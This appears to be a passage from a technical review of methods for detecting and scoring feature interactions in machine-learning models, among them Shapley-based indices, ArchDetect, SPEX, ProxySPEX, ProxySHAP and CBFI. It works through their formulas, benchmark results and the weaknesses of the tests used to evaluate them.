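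The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function's value at one point from its derivatives at another. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the pair score is the sum of j's influence on the Shapley value of i and i's influence on the Shapley value of j. For x₁ and x₂, each influence is ⅔.

Tsai and colleagues object that the axiom favours the largest groups too much, because the score for a single feature ignores every context in which another feature is on. They start from a different property of Shapley values, which is that they give the best additive approximation to the masked outputs under a particular weighting. Their index, Faith-Shap, extends the approximation to pairs. It chooses scores for single features and pairs that minimize

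Σ μ(S) · [ v(S) − (sum of the scores of all features and pairs inside S) ]²,

where the sum covers all the partly masked inputs. The weight μ(S) is proportional to 1 / [C(p, |S|) · |S| · (p − |S|)], with C(p, |S|) for the number of sets of that size. The fit must also be exact when all the features are off and when all are on, which gives efficiency. For a pair, the solution is

Σ [ 6 (|T| + 1)! (p − |T| − 1)! / (p + 1)! ] · Δᵢⱼ(T).

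With three features, Faith-Shap's weights are again ½ and ½, the same as the Shapley interaction index's, so the pair x₁ and x₂ scores 1.5. With four features, the two indices differ. Contexts with zero, one and two other features switched on have total weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under Faith-Shap, ⅓ each under the Shapley interaction index, and ½, ⅓ and ⅙ under Shapley-Taylor.

In the example, Faith-Shap also gives each of the remaining pairs a score of 0.5 and each single feature a score of −⅙. For each of the six partly masked inputs, the sum of the scores for the features left on and any pair they form differs from the true output by ⅙. The same sum with Shapley-Taylor scores matches the output when only one feature is on, but is off by ⅓ when two are on. The total squared error over the six inputs is ⅙ for Faith-Shap and ⅓ for Shapley-Taylor.

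Faith-Shap approximates the masked outputs better than Shapley-Taylor because it is defined to minimize a weighted approximation error. Both indices satisfy the same four axioms, and Faith-Shap is unique only among indices that minimize this kind of error, so best fit is an extra condition beyond those axioms. Tsai and colleagues argue that Faith-Shap needs no unnatural extra axiom, but whether best fit is a more natural condition depends on what the scores are for.

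These scores all agree when a function contains no interaction larger than a pair, because a pair's mixed difference is then the same in every context. For x₁ + x₁x₂², an example from Baniecki and colleagues, they all assign the whole x₁x₂² term to the pair, while Integrated Hessians assigns the pair only four ninths of it.

### When the weights decide the sign

With larger interactions, the weighting can decide whether two features appear to help or hinder each other. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a task for up to 11 people. Nobody can do it alone, so a team of zero or one produces nothing. A team of s people, with s at least two, produces

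s − c · s(s − 1)/2.

Each person adds 1, and each pair subtracts c because the two may not cooperate. With c = 0.1, the mixed difference of two people is 1.9 if nobody else is present, because neither can work alone. It is −1.1 if one other person is present and −0.1 if two or more are.

The Harsanyi dividend of each pair is therefore 1.9. The Shapley-Taylor score is 0.1, the Shapley interaction index is 0, and the Faith-Shap score is −0.091. Tsai and colleagues expect a score close to −c, the effect in all but the smallest teams, and Faith-Shap comes closest. But 1.9 describes two people working on their own just as accurately, and a single signed number can't represent both effects.

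A score of zero is a bigger problem for detection. All 55 pairs interact, but the Shapley interaction index is zero for every pair at c = 0.1, as is Shapley-Taylor at c = 0.2 and Faith-Shap at c = 1/110. As with partial dependence, positive and negative effects cancel in the average.

### ArchDetect's two contexts

ArchDetect, the detection step of Archipelago, prevents this cancellation by squaring each mixed difference before averaging. In *How does this interaction affect me?*, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu define the strength of a pair in context T as

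ωᵢⱼ(T) = [ Δᵢⱼ(T) / (hᵢhⱼ) ]²,

where hᵢ is the distance between feature i's value and its baseline. They set both distances to 1 for text and images. Averaging ω over all contexts would give a positive number exactly when the two features interact somewhere among the masked inputs. With forty features, however, each pair has about 275 billion contexts. ArchDetect uses only two of them:

½ · [ ω with all other features on + ω with all other features off ].

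For x₁ and x₂ in the running example, this is (2² + 1²)/2 = 2.5. It is larger than the other scores only because of the squaring. The table compares all the scores for this example and for two members of the team with c = 0.1.

| Score | Weight with x₃ off | Weight with x₃ on | x₁ and x₂ | x₁ and x₃ | Two team members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi dividend | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |
| Shapley interaction index | ½ | ½ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
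| Shapley-Taylor | ⅔ | ⅓ | 4/3 | ⅓ | 0.1 |
| Faith-Shap | ½ | ½ | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.091 |
| ArchDetect (squared differences) | ½ | ½ | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.81 |

ArchDetect's two contexts do not follow from any Shapley axiom. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu include the context with everything on because important interactions often involve several parts of the actual input. For example, if a network recognizes a cat only when it detects an ear, a nose and fur, the interaction between ear and nose appears only while the fur is visible. The context with everything off helps to establish completeness for ArchAttribute, the other half of Archipelago. Completeness, also called the efficiency axiom, means that ArchAttribute's scores for separate groups add up to the change in output.

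ArchDetect is fast because it uses only two contexts. For forty features, it can score all 780 pairs from 1,642 network outputs, because each pair shares most of its outputs with other pairs. Computing the Shapley-based indices exactly generally requires all 2ᵖ outputs for p features, so software has to estimate them when there are many features.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu justify the shortcut by assuming that no interaction among more than three features depends on a mixture of input values and baseline values. They argue that a blank token has no meaning and so shouldn't combine with real words to produce a special effect. But the absence of a word can matter, as in x₁x₂x₃(1 − x₄), where three words form an idiom and a fourth cancels it. When the sentence being explained contains all four words, ArchDetect gives x₁ and x₂ a score of zero, because they interact only when x₃ is on and x₄ is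 off. The Shapley interaction index gives them ⅙.

In this case, ArchDetect can still recover the group by merging overlapping pairs. Each word of the idiom interacts with x₄ when the other two are on, so ArchDetect finds three pairs that share x₄ and merges them into one group of four. But merging would also group all three features in x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, although the function has no three-way interaction. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu accept this because groups that don't overlap are easier to display and ArchAttribute needs them.

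### The forty-feature test

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu tested the detector on four functions of forty features, with an input of all 1s and a baseline of all −1s. Each function adds up all forty features and then includes two sets of interactions:

- F₁ contains products: every pair among features 1–10, and every feature in 11–20 with every feature in 21–30.
- F₂ contains two AND terms. One requires features 1–20 to be on, and the other requires 11–30 to be on.
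- F₃ requires features 1–20 to be off in its first AND term, and 11–30 to be on in its second.
- F₄ requires features 1 and 2 to be on and feature 3 to be off in its first AND term, and 11–30 to be on in its second.

An AND term equals 1 when its requirements are met and −1 otherwise. These functions have different formulas from F1 and F2 in the NID benchmark. The table gives the AUC for ranking the pairs.

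| Function | ArchDetect | NID | ANOVA | Shapley-Taylor | Shapley interaction index | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ (products) | 1.0 | 0.94 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| F₂ (AND) | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| F₃ (AND) | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | – |
| F₄ (AND) | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |

All the methods did well on the products, because the mixed difference of two multiplied features is the same in every context. On the AND functions, the competing methods did little better than guessing. Integrated Hessians has no results for these functions, since an AND term has no useful derivatives.

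The AND interactions are hard to find because they appear only in particular contexts. For two features in a twenty-feature AND term, the mixed difference is 2 when the other eighteen have their required values and 0 otherwise. If a coin flip decides whether each feature is on, those eighteen all have their required values in about one context out of 262,144. ArchDetect finds these interactions immediately because it always includes two contexts, one with all the other features on and one with all of them off.

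The two Shapley-based indices scored low because of sampling. Calculated exactly, both give a nonzero score to every true pair in these functions and zero to every false one, so ranking pairs by absolute score would produce an AUC of 1. For F₂, the exact Shapley interaction index gives each true pair at least 2/19. But existing implementations use random contexts, as Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu point out, and the samples evidently missed the contexts that mattered.

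The results for F₄ fit this explanation. Three of its 193 true pairs come from the small AND term, which is easy to detect with random contexts. A method that ranked those three pairs first and ordered the rest at random would have an AUC of 0.508, and both indices scored 0.51. Sampling contexts according to each index's own weights could have helped. With the Shapley interaction index's weights, about one context in 19 reveals an interaction in a twenty-feature AND term that requires every feature to be on, so a hundred draws per pair would almost always be enough. With the Shapley-Taylor weights, only about one in 190 does, so the same reliability would take about a thousand draws. ArchDetect would need far fewer outputs in either case.

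ANOVA and NID have a different problem because they need data. If the rows were random combinations of −1 and 1, all twenty features would have their required values in about one row in a million. A network trained on such data would have almost no chance to learn the AND term, so NID's low score would be little evidence of how well NID detects interactions from the weights.

*How does this interaction affect me?* describes the functions as suited to ArchDetect's contexts, and attributes the other methods' failures to their not being designed for such interactions. A small change to the functions would reverse the result. If an AND term required features 1–10 to be on and 11–20 to be off, both of ArchDetect's contexts would miss it, so all 190 pairs of those features would score zero and there would be none to merge. The test also used the known functions directly, so ArchDetect's perfect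 scores don't show how well it recovers interactions from a network that has learned a function imperfectly.

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu checked the choice of contexts on two real networks, the image classifier ResNet152 and a BERT model that rates film reviews. They added contexts one at a time and measured how much the list of top pairs changed. Adding the all-off context to the all-on context changed the list considerably, but a third, random context changed it much less, and the list soon settled. They take this as support for leaving out the mixed contexts, but the support is fairly weak because each new context has less influence on the average than the one before. A random context is also unlikely to reveal an interaction that needs one specific mixture, as in the AND functions.

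They also compared attributions with people's ratings of film-review phrases on a scale from negative to positive. For phrases in the top and bottom tenth of each method's scores, ArchAttribute's scores had a correlation of 0.836 with the ratings, compared with 0.286 for Shapley-Taylor and −0.018 for the Shapley interaction index. This is good evidence that ArchAttribute's scores are easier to interpret as sentiment. It provides little evidence about detection, because the ratings don't measure whether the words in a phrase interact.

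## Searching among many features and large groups

ArchDetect tests each pair of features in only two contexts, but 1,000 features, such as the words of a long film review, form 499,500 pairs, and scoring them all for a single prediction takes 1,001,002 network outputs. The same features form about 166 million triples. Even in one context, with all other features off, each triple needs its own network output, so testing them all takes more than 166 million outputs. NID avoids this by searching greedily through the weights, but methods that use only the network's outputs have to find the interacting groups without testing every one.

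### Assumptions that shorten the search

Most of these methods assume sparsity (only a few groups of features interact noticeably), low degree (these groups are small) and hierarchy (larger groups build on smaller ones that also have an effect).

Simple functions of binary features can violate each assumption. In (x₁ + … + x₁₀₀₀)², every pair interacts with the same strength, so no short list of pairs describes the function. An AND of twenty features contains only one interaction, but the group is so large that random masks almost always miss it.

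Parity violates the hierarchy assumption. Suppose the output is 1 when an odd number of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on, and 0 otherwise. Switching on x₁ raises the output by 1 in half the contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect is zero. The mixed difference of x₁ and x₂ is −2 when x₃ is off and +2 when x₃ is on, which also averages to zero. Only the three-way interaction has a nonzero average. Each pair still interacts, but a search that averages over many contexts can miss these interactions.

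### Testing pairs only among important features

Hierarchical testing first looks for important features, then tests for interactions only among those. Lee, Sood and Craven (2018), in *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution*, arrange the features in a tree of groups, such as neighbouring regions of a genome. They erase or shuffle a whole group's values and test whether the model's error rises consistently across the test examples. If it does, they test the smaller groups inside that group, and continue down to single features. A correction at each level controls the false discovery rate. For each pair of features that passed, they test whether their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

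The method was tested on formulas with 500 features, of which 50 mattered and formed 50 interacting pairs. Random noise added to each formula imitated the errors of a trained model. A filter that kept exactly the 50 features that mattered would reduce the search from 124,750 pairs to 1,225.

| Test examples | Important features and groups found | Interactions found |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 72% | 13% |
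| 128 | 85% | 54% |
| 1,024 | 94% | 84% |
| 16,384 | 98% | 95% |

The false discovery rate stayed at or below 5% throughout. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower rate for interactions to the filter, because the method loses a pair whenever either member fails the first test.

The filter is most likely to miss features that matter only jointly, but this test contained none, because every interacting feature also had a main effect. For example, a network might predict a high risk if a patient's record contains either of two entries that mention asthma. If the entries always occur together, erasing one doesn't change the prediction, so neither passes the filter and the method never tests the pair. If they share a group in the tree, the group can pass, but the method still doesn't identify the interaction inside it.

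Parity causes less trouble for this filter, because changing one feature always changes the output when the others stay at their real values. A filter based on average effects over all contexts would miss parity. The tree can also hide important features. If a network subtracts one reading from another and the two are always equal, erasing both leaves the output at zero. The group then fails, so the method never tests its members.

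### Decoding interactions from chosen masks

SPEX searches for groups of up to five features without first testing single ones. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the masked output as a Fourier sum,

v(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S∩T|) F(T), summed over all groups T,

where S is the set of features left on. The coefficient F(T) counts positively when an even number of the group's features are on, and negatively when an odd number are. For a pair, it equals a quarter of the mixed difference averaged equally over all contexts. In the earlier example x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the mixed differences of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 2, so their coefficient is 1.5/4 = 0.375.

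Whether a function is sparse depends on this choice of representation. Parity of twenty features has only one nonzero Fourier coefficient besides the constant, but more than a million nonzero Harsanyi dividends. A twenty-feature AND term has one dividend, but more than a million tiny Fourier coefficients. Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form because it limits noise. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs, while a dividend adds and subtracts them, so small errors can accumulate in a dividend. They report that an earlier dividend-based algorithm failed in practice for this reason.

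SPEX starts with eight random masks and forms all 256 combinations of them. A Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs gives 256 sums of coefficients, and each group's coefficient appears in exactly one sum. If only about a hundred coefficients are large, many sums contain just one large coefficient.

To identify the group behind a sum, SPEX repeats the 256 masks with a chosen set of features flipped from on to off or the reverse. The coefficient changes sign if its group contains an odd number of the flipped features. For example, suppose there are seven features and a sum contains only the coefficient of a single feature. Flipping three sets separately can identify that feature: {4, 5, 6, 7}, {2, 3, 6, 7} and {1, 3, 5, 7}. If the sign changes for the first and third sets but not the second, the feature is 5.

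Larger groups require more flips, which SPEX takes from a BCH code, a type of code used to correct errors in transmitted messages. SPEX treats the pattern of sign changes as the message and the smaller coefficients in the same sum as noise. About 50 flips are enough for 500 features. The basic decoder can recover a group if the number of features in the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it tolerates three wrong signs for a pair but none for a group of five. SPEX also retries with the least certain signs reversed, which corrects some further errors.

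SPEX then subtracts each coefficient it has found from the sums. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its sum, so SPEX repeats the decoding until it finds no new coefficients. It uses three independent sets of masks, for a total of 43,008 outputs for an input of about 1,000 to 2,000 features.

Kang and colleagues test the result by predicting the network's output for 10,000 new random masks. The score is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain. The table compares the average R² of SPEX with that of the better of two additive models. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the fraction of the additive model's unexplained variation that SPEX explains.

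| Task and model | Features | Network outputs | Additive R² | SPEX R² | Share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 78% |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 128–255 words | 31,488–35,328 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 51% |
| Film reviews, DistilBERT | 512–1,013 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 31% |
| HotpotQA questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 21% |
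| DROP questions, Llama-3.2-3B | 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 13% |

SPEX predicts better than the additive models in every row, but for long inputs it leaves most of the remaining variation unexplained. Its main advantage is that it can run on inputs where other interaction methods can't. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, a regression on all pairs reached 0.90, close to SPEX's 0.93. On HotpotQA questions with 32 to 63 sentences, the regression did slightly better than SPEX, scoring 0.59 against 0.57.

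SPEX also scored 0.71 on reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words. But a standard DistilBERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so many words in these reviews probably never reached the network. The score is therefore only weak evidence that SPEX can find interactions among a thousand features that all affect the output.

### Fitting trees to the masked outputs

Computing tens of thousands of outputs from a large model takes a lot of compute. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by assuming hierarchy, meaning that when a group of features has a large coefficient, the smaller groups within it tend to have large coefficients too. To check this assumption, they ran SPEX on film reviews and captioned images until R² exceeded 0.9, and listed the largest coefficients. For each group on the list, they calculated what share of the groups formed by leaving out one feature were also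 listed. The average was above 80%.

This measure partly overstates the hierarchy. A single feature counts as fully hierarchical if the constant term is on the list, so a list with no interactions could score 100%. The Fourier form also creates hierarchy by itself. The function x₁x₂x₃ has only a three-way dividend, but its Fourier coefficients are equally large for the triple, all three pairs and all three single features. The result supports using hierarchy to find Fourier coefficients, but doesn't show that networks build large interactions out of small ones.

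ProxySPEX switches each feature on or off at random, records the network's outputs, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict them. Boosting adds decision trees one at a time, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. The finished ensemble is a proxy for the network, and an algorithm can calculate the ensemble's Fourier coefficients exactly.

The calculation works upwards from the leaves. At a split on feature i, let L be a group's coefficient in the branch where i is off, and R its coefficient in the branch where i is on. The group's new coefficient is (L + R)/2, and the coefficient of the same group with i added is (L − R)/2. For a tree that returns 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both on, this gives the pair a coefficient of ¼, which is the correct value for a mixed difference of 1. About 200 coefficients are usually enough to predict as well as the whole ensemble.

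Trees suit hierarchical functions because they grow greedily, choosing each split by how much it immediately reduces the error. If x₁ has an effect alone, the tree splits on it and can then find the effect of x₂ inside one of the branches. For parity of five features, no single split reduces the error, so the tree has no basis for choosing the right features. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness in a simulation with ten random five-feature groups and no smaller ones, where the trees did poorly. When the researchers added every subset of those groups, the trees beat a linear model, a random forest and a small neural network.

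They tested ProxySPEX with between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n masks for n features. The table gives the number of masks at the largest budget.

| Task | Model | Features | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | 256–512 words | 16,384–36,864 |
| DROP questions | Llama | 256–512 words | 16,384–36,864 |
| HotpotQA questions | Llama | 64–128 sentences | 3,072–7,168 |
| Captioned images | CLIP | 60–85 image patches and words | about 2,800–4,400 |

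The main text of *ProxySPEX* lists 8-billion-parameter Llama models for the two question-answering tasks, but its appendix lists a 3-billion-parameter one. On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than an additive model. For film reviews and captioned images, it matched SPEX with about a tenth as many outputs. Total running time fell by a factor of only three to five, because ProxySPEX spends more time on calculations after collecting the outputs.

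### Correcting the proxy

The scores from ProxySPEX describe the trees, so any error in the trees carries over to the scores. In May 2026, Thies and colleagues proposed ProxySHAP, which estimates Shapley and Banzhaf interactions and can correct for the difference between the trees and the network. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every context equal weight, so for a pair it is four times the Fourier coefficient.

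ProxySHAP also fits boosted trees to masked outputs, but it calculates the scores directly from the leaves. An input reaches a leaf only if certain features are on and others are off. Each leaf therefore adds a known amount to the score of every group whose features all appear on its path. The time to score one group grows with the size of the trees, while the worst-case time to extract Fourier coefficients grows exponentially with the trees' depth.

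The correction relies on linearity. If φ is the score of a group, v the network's masked output and u the output of the trees, then

φ(v) = φ(u) + φ(v − u).

ProxySHAP calculates φ(u) exactly and estimates φ(v − u) from the trees' errors on the sampled masks. The total is exact when every possible mask is used, but with fewer masks the estimate can add more random error than it removes. For groups of k features, with k at least 2, the proven upper bound on the estimate's variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks. For triples among 100 features, n^(k−1) is 10,000. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masks is much larger than n^(k−1).

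Tests of ProxySHAP on 54 datasets mostly compared its scores with the exact index values. This comparison checks individual interactions, which a test on unseen masks does not. ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method, often by orders of magnitude. It also worked with more than 1,000 features.

For ordinary networks, the exact values are available only up to 25 features. The larger tests used tree models, graph networks and synthetic functions, whose exact values are easier to calculate. These tests don't establish the same accuracy for a language model that reads 1,000 words. Thies and colleagues acknowledge that tree proxies may have an advantage when the explained model also consists of trees, but ProxySHAP kept its lead on other kinds of model.

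On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they explained 200 image–caption pairs with about 60 to 72 features each, using between 1,000 and 100,000 outputs. Exact values weren't available, so they added and removed features in an order based on the scores and measured the change in output. ProxySHAP did better than ProxySPEX and the original regression method. The correction made the calculation take about ten times as long without improving the results.

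### Accurate predictions from wrong interactions

Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues call an explanation "faithful" if the recovered coefficients predict the network's output on new masked inputs. This tests the explanation against the fitted function, and only at masked versions of one input. Butler and colleagues argue that high faithfulness also implies accurate coefficients. Over all possible masks, and with the correct average output, the two are linked by

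1 − R² = Σ (estimated F(T) − true F(T))² / Σ (true F(T))²,

where both sums leave out the constant term. An R² of exactly 1 therefore means that every coefficient is right. But a lower score limits only the total error, and a few weak interactions make little difference to the total. Suppose a function has ten single-feature coefficients of size 1 and one pair with a coefficient of 0.5. An explanation that leaves out the true pair and reports a false pair of the same size still has an R² of 0.95.

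Redundant features can hide an interaction almost completely. Suppose a network can answer a question only if it receives sentence A and at least one of five other sentences that all state the same second fact. Random masks leave at least one of the five in place 97% of the time. An explanation that uses sentence A alone therefore reaches an R² of 0.94, even though A has no effect without at least one of the five.

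A proxy can also replace one large group with several smaller ones. For x₁x₂x₃, a proxy with the correct Fourier coefficients for the single features and pairs, but none for the triple, has an R² of 6/7, or about 0.86. Converted to Harsanyi dividends, it gives each pair a score of 0.5. The true dividend of every pair is zero, because the product is zero whenever the third feature is off.

The score also depends on the choice of test masks. Random masks switch off about half the features, so they rarely resemble the original input. If a function includes a twenty-feature AND term, there is only about a 1% chance that any of 10,000 test masks switches on all twenty. An explanation can therefore omit the term and still score close to 1, even if the term determines the output for the complete input, which is the prediction being explained.

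Kang and colleagues also checked SPEX in ways that don't depend on predicting random masks. On HotpotQA, where people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question, the top ten interactions from SPEX contained more of the marked sentences than the top ten from either of two exhaustive methods. This is encouraging, but a network may use different sentences from the ones people need. In another case, Llama-3.2-3B answered a modified trolley problem correctly only 11.8% of the time, and SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the last sentence. Removing that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, which is evidence that the sentence had a negative effect overall but doesn't confirm any particular interaction within it.

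Measuring the mixed difference of a reported pair is a more direct check. It takes four outputs per context, so checking 200 pairs in ten contexts each takes at most 8,000 outputs. These measurements can reveal false pairs but not groups that the search missed.

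## Tests against known formulas

Most tests of interaction detectors generate data from a known formula, train a model on the data, and compare the detector's ranking of feature pairs with the pairs that share a term in the formula.

A detector can score poorly in such a test because it missed an interaction in the network or because the network never learned that interaction. NID's low score on F6 is an example of the second cause, because the network seems to have fitted a three-way interaction with separate parabolas. Running the detector on the formula itself removes the second cause, since the formula contains every true interaction. This works for any method that needs only outputs, but not for NID and PID, which need a network's weights.

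### The same test on formulas and on networks

Oh ran eight formulas both ways. Each has eight features between 0 and 1, some of them irrelevant.

| Scenario | Formula | Interacting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ | 0 |
| Pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ | 1 |
| Suppressor | 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃ | 1 |
| Two pairs | 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅ | 2 |
| Exclusive or | 1 if exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is high, plus 0.5x₃ | 1 |
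| Three-way | 10x₁x₂x₃ | 3 |
| Conditional | 4x₁x₂ if x₅ > 0.5, otherwise x₁ | 3 |
| Correlated | as Pair, with x₁ and x₃ correlated | 1 |

For each formula, Oh trained a neural network, a random forest and an XGBoost model on 3,000 slightly noisy rows, then explained 20 predictions. Oh ran the whole procedure five times. Oh's method, localized CBFI, scores a pair of features by its mixed difference with all other features left on, averaged over 200 baselines drawn from the data. The comparison also includes k-SII, a variant of the Shapley interaction index whose scores add up to the prediction, and H², the partial dependence score.

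The table gives averages over the seven formulas that contain interactions. Precision is the share of true pairs among the k highest-ranked pairs, where k is the number of true pairs in the formula. CBFI and k-SII rank the pairs for each prediction, while H² gives one ranking for the whole data set.

| Method | Precision on the formula | Precision on the neural network | AUC on the formula | AUC on the neural network |
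|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | 1.000 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| CBFI | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.990 | 0.955 |
| H² | 1.000 | 0.152 | – | – |

CBFI's AUC on the formulas is 0.990, and the shortfall from 1 can only come from the detector. The conditional formula probably explains it. When x₅ is below 0.5 in the input, the output is x₁, so the mixed difference of x₁ and x₂ is zero and the pair ties with pairs that don't interact. If this happened for half the inputs and nothing else went wrong, the average AUC would be 0.988. The other method, k-SII, also evaluates contexts in which x₅ takes other values, so it finds the pair.

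On the networks, CBFI's precision falls to 0.856. k-SII reached 0.948 on the same networks, so they are not the main reason for the drop. Oh attributes the gap mostly to sampling noise in CBFI, which can hide weak interactions when a formula contains several. Averaging reduces this noise, and when Oh averaged the scores over the 20 inputs, both methods ranked the true pairs first in every scenario and on every model.

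H² is perfect on the formulas but not much better than guessing on the networks, where random rankings would have a precision of about 0.06. The likely cause is a weakness that Gao and Sun found in tree models, where H² gives high scores to false pairs with very faint interactions. Trained networks contain such interactions and formulas don't, so testing only on formulas would miss the problem. H² does worse on the networks than on the tree models, where it scored 0.543 on XGBoost and 1.000 on the random forests.

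When x₁ and x₃ were correlated, drawing the replacement values from similar rows made CBFI less accurate at finding the true pair.

Even a correct score isn't enough to tell how two features interact, because different interactions can have the same score. Oh gives two rules that depend on whether each feature is high, meaning above 0.5. Under an OR rule with both features high, each makes the other redundant. Under an AND rule with x₁ high and x₂ low, the low x₂ prevents x₁ from having any effect. With independent draws as the baseline, the mixed difference is −0.25 in both cases. Under OR, the average output is 0.75 with both features switched off and 1 in the other three cases. Under AND, it is 0.25 with both off, 0.5 with only x₁ on, and 0 whenever x₂ is on.

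To distinguish such cases, CBFI also measures the effect of the remaining features without x₁. If they reproduce at least half of the effect x₁ has lost, CBFI labels x₁ redundant; otherwise, it labels x₁ gated. On the neural networks, CBFI identified the correct mechanism in 86% of cases. Rules based only on k-SII's scores for x₁ and the pair were correct in 49% and never separated redundant from gated features. But k-SII reached 89% once Oh added the total score of the remaining features to its rules, so the improvement comes from this extra information rather than from CBFI's way of measuring interactions.

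### Ranking pairs in twelve functions

Gao and Sun found the reversals of H² in a comparison that uses only trained models and also includes NID and Integrated Hessians. They took the ten formulas from NID's original test and added 20 irrelevant features to each, which gives 435 feature pairs per formula. They also included two simpler functions. For each of the twelve functions, they generated 10,000 rows and repeated the test with 32 random seeds.

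The two reported metrics are Recall@15 and average precision. Recall@15 is the share of the true pairs that rank in the top 15. None of the ten formulas has more than 15 true pairs, so a perfect ranking scores 1. Average precision is the average, over all true pairs, of the share of pairs ranked at or above each one that are true. It falls whenever false pairs rank above true ones.

| Method | Model | Recall@15 | Average precision |
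|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction energy | Softplus network | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | Softplus network | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| NID | Softplus network | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Interaction energy | XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Archipelago | not stated | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| SHAP-IQ | not stated | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Faith-Shap | not stated | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The first three rows are the most informative, because all three methods scored the same networks. Integrated Hessians and the energy found almost the same pairs, although they work in very different ways. NID did much worse than both. The energy's Recall@15 was also 0.07 higher on the networks than on XGBoost, so changing the model can matter as much as changing the detector.

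The last three methods were run using their reference implementations. Gao and Sun don't name a model for them, so some of the gap between them and the top method may come from the model rather than the methods. SHAP-IQ estimates Shapley-based interaction scores by sampling.

Gao and Sun compare their own method, ranking pairs by energy, with its competitors, and it does well. Similarly, NID, ArchDetect and Integrated Hessians each came first or tied for first in the papers that introduced them. Oh is an exception, reporting a benchmark in which another method does better than Oh's own. Gao and Sun's finding that Integrated Hessians nearly equals the energy is also fairly credible, because they had no incentive to make a competitor look good.

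NID's average AUC of 0.92 in its original test is compatible with its result here. In a test with 45 pairs, ten of them true, an AUC of 0.92 means that a true pair ranks below about three false ones on average. With 435 pairs, the same AUC means that it ranks below about 34, so most true pairs could fall outside the top 15. The networks in the two tests also differ. Tsang and colleagues trained ReLU networks with an L1 penalty, which discourages hidden units that cancel each other, and NID would be at a disadvantage on networks trained without that penalty.

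Archipelago's results probably differ because the test functions differ. In ArchDetect's own test, every true interaction appeared in at least one of the two contexts the method examines. The ten formulas here are mostly smooth functions of continuous features, and two contexts don't fully show how those features interact.

### True pairs with almost no interaction

On F1 to F10, a pair counts as true however small its joint effect. Gao and Sun calculated the actual strength of every true pair from the formulas, as the square root of the energy divided by the standard deviation of the function. Of the 104 true pairs, 40 had a strength below 2%. The number for each formula can be worked out from the pairs that their selection method kept for a neural network, because it kept exactly those above 2%.

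| | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 | F7 | F8 | F9 | F10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs counted as true | 11 | 11 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 6 | 104 |
| Strength above 2% | 7 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 64 |

Of the 40 weak pairs, 38 come from splitting a larger interaction into pairs. A five-way term adds ten pairs to the list, but each pair can have very little effect on its own. For example, if the features in the product x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging over x₆, x₇ and x₈ leaves x₄x₅/8.

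The other two pairs have no interaction over the sampled range. A term such as |x₆ + x₇| equals x₆ + x₇, which has no interaction, when the features range from 0 to 1, as in the data that Gao and Sun used. If they range from −1 to 1, the same term contains a strong interaction, with a mixed difference of 4 between the corners. A label that is correct in one study can therefore be wrong in another that samples the same formula over a different range.

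A strength of 2% corresponds to 0.04% of the function's variance, so a network loses almost no accuracy by ignoring the interaction in such a pair. If it does, a detector that describes the network correctly will give the pair a low score, and the test will count this as a miss. In F6, only two of the eight pairs exceed 2%, and the weak ones probably include the pairs among x₈, x₉ and x₁₀, which NID ranked low.

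The effect on the scores can be large. A detector that ranked all the pairs above 2% first and ordered the rest at random would average an AUC of only 0.83 on the ten formulas. In NID's original test, NID averaged 0.92 and Additive Groves averaged 0.87. Part of that difference may therefore come from interactions too small to matter, although the interaction strengths were different in that test because the features had a different range.

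Recall@15 has the same problem. A detector that found every pair above 2% and none below it would score about 0.72 on the twelve functions, provided the two additional functions contain no weak pairs. NID scored 0.67, SHAP-IQ 0.72 and Archipelago 0.77. These methods may have missed mostly unimportant pairs, but an average over functions can't show which pairs they missed. The energy scored 0.95, so the softplus networks learned many of the weak interactions too, well enough for the energy to rank them above hundreds of irrelevant pairs.

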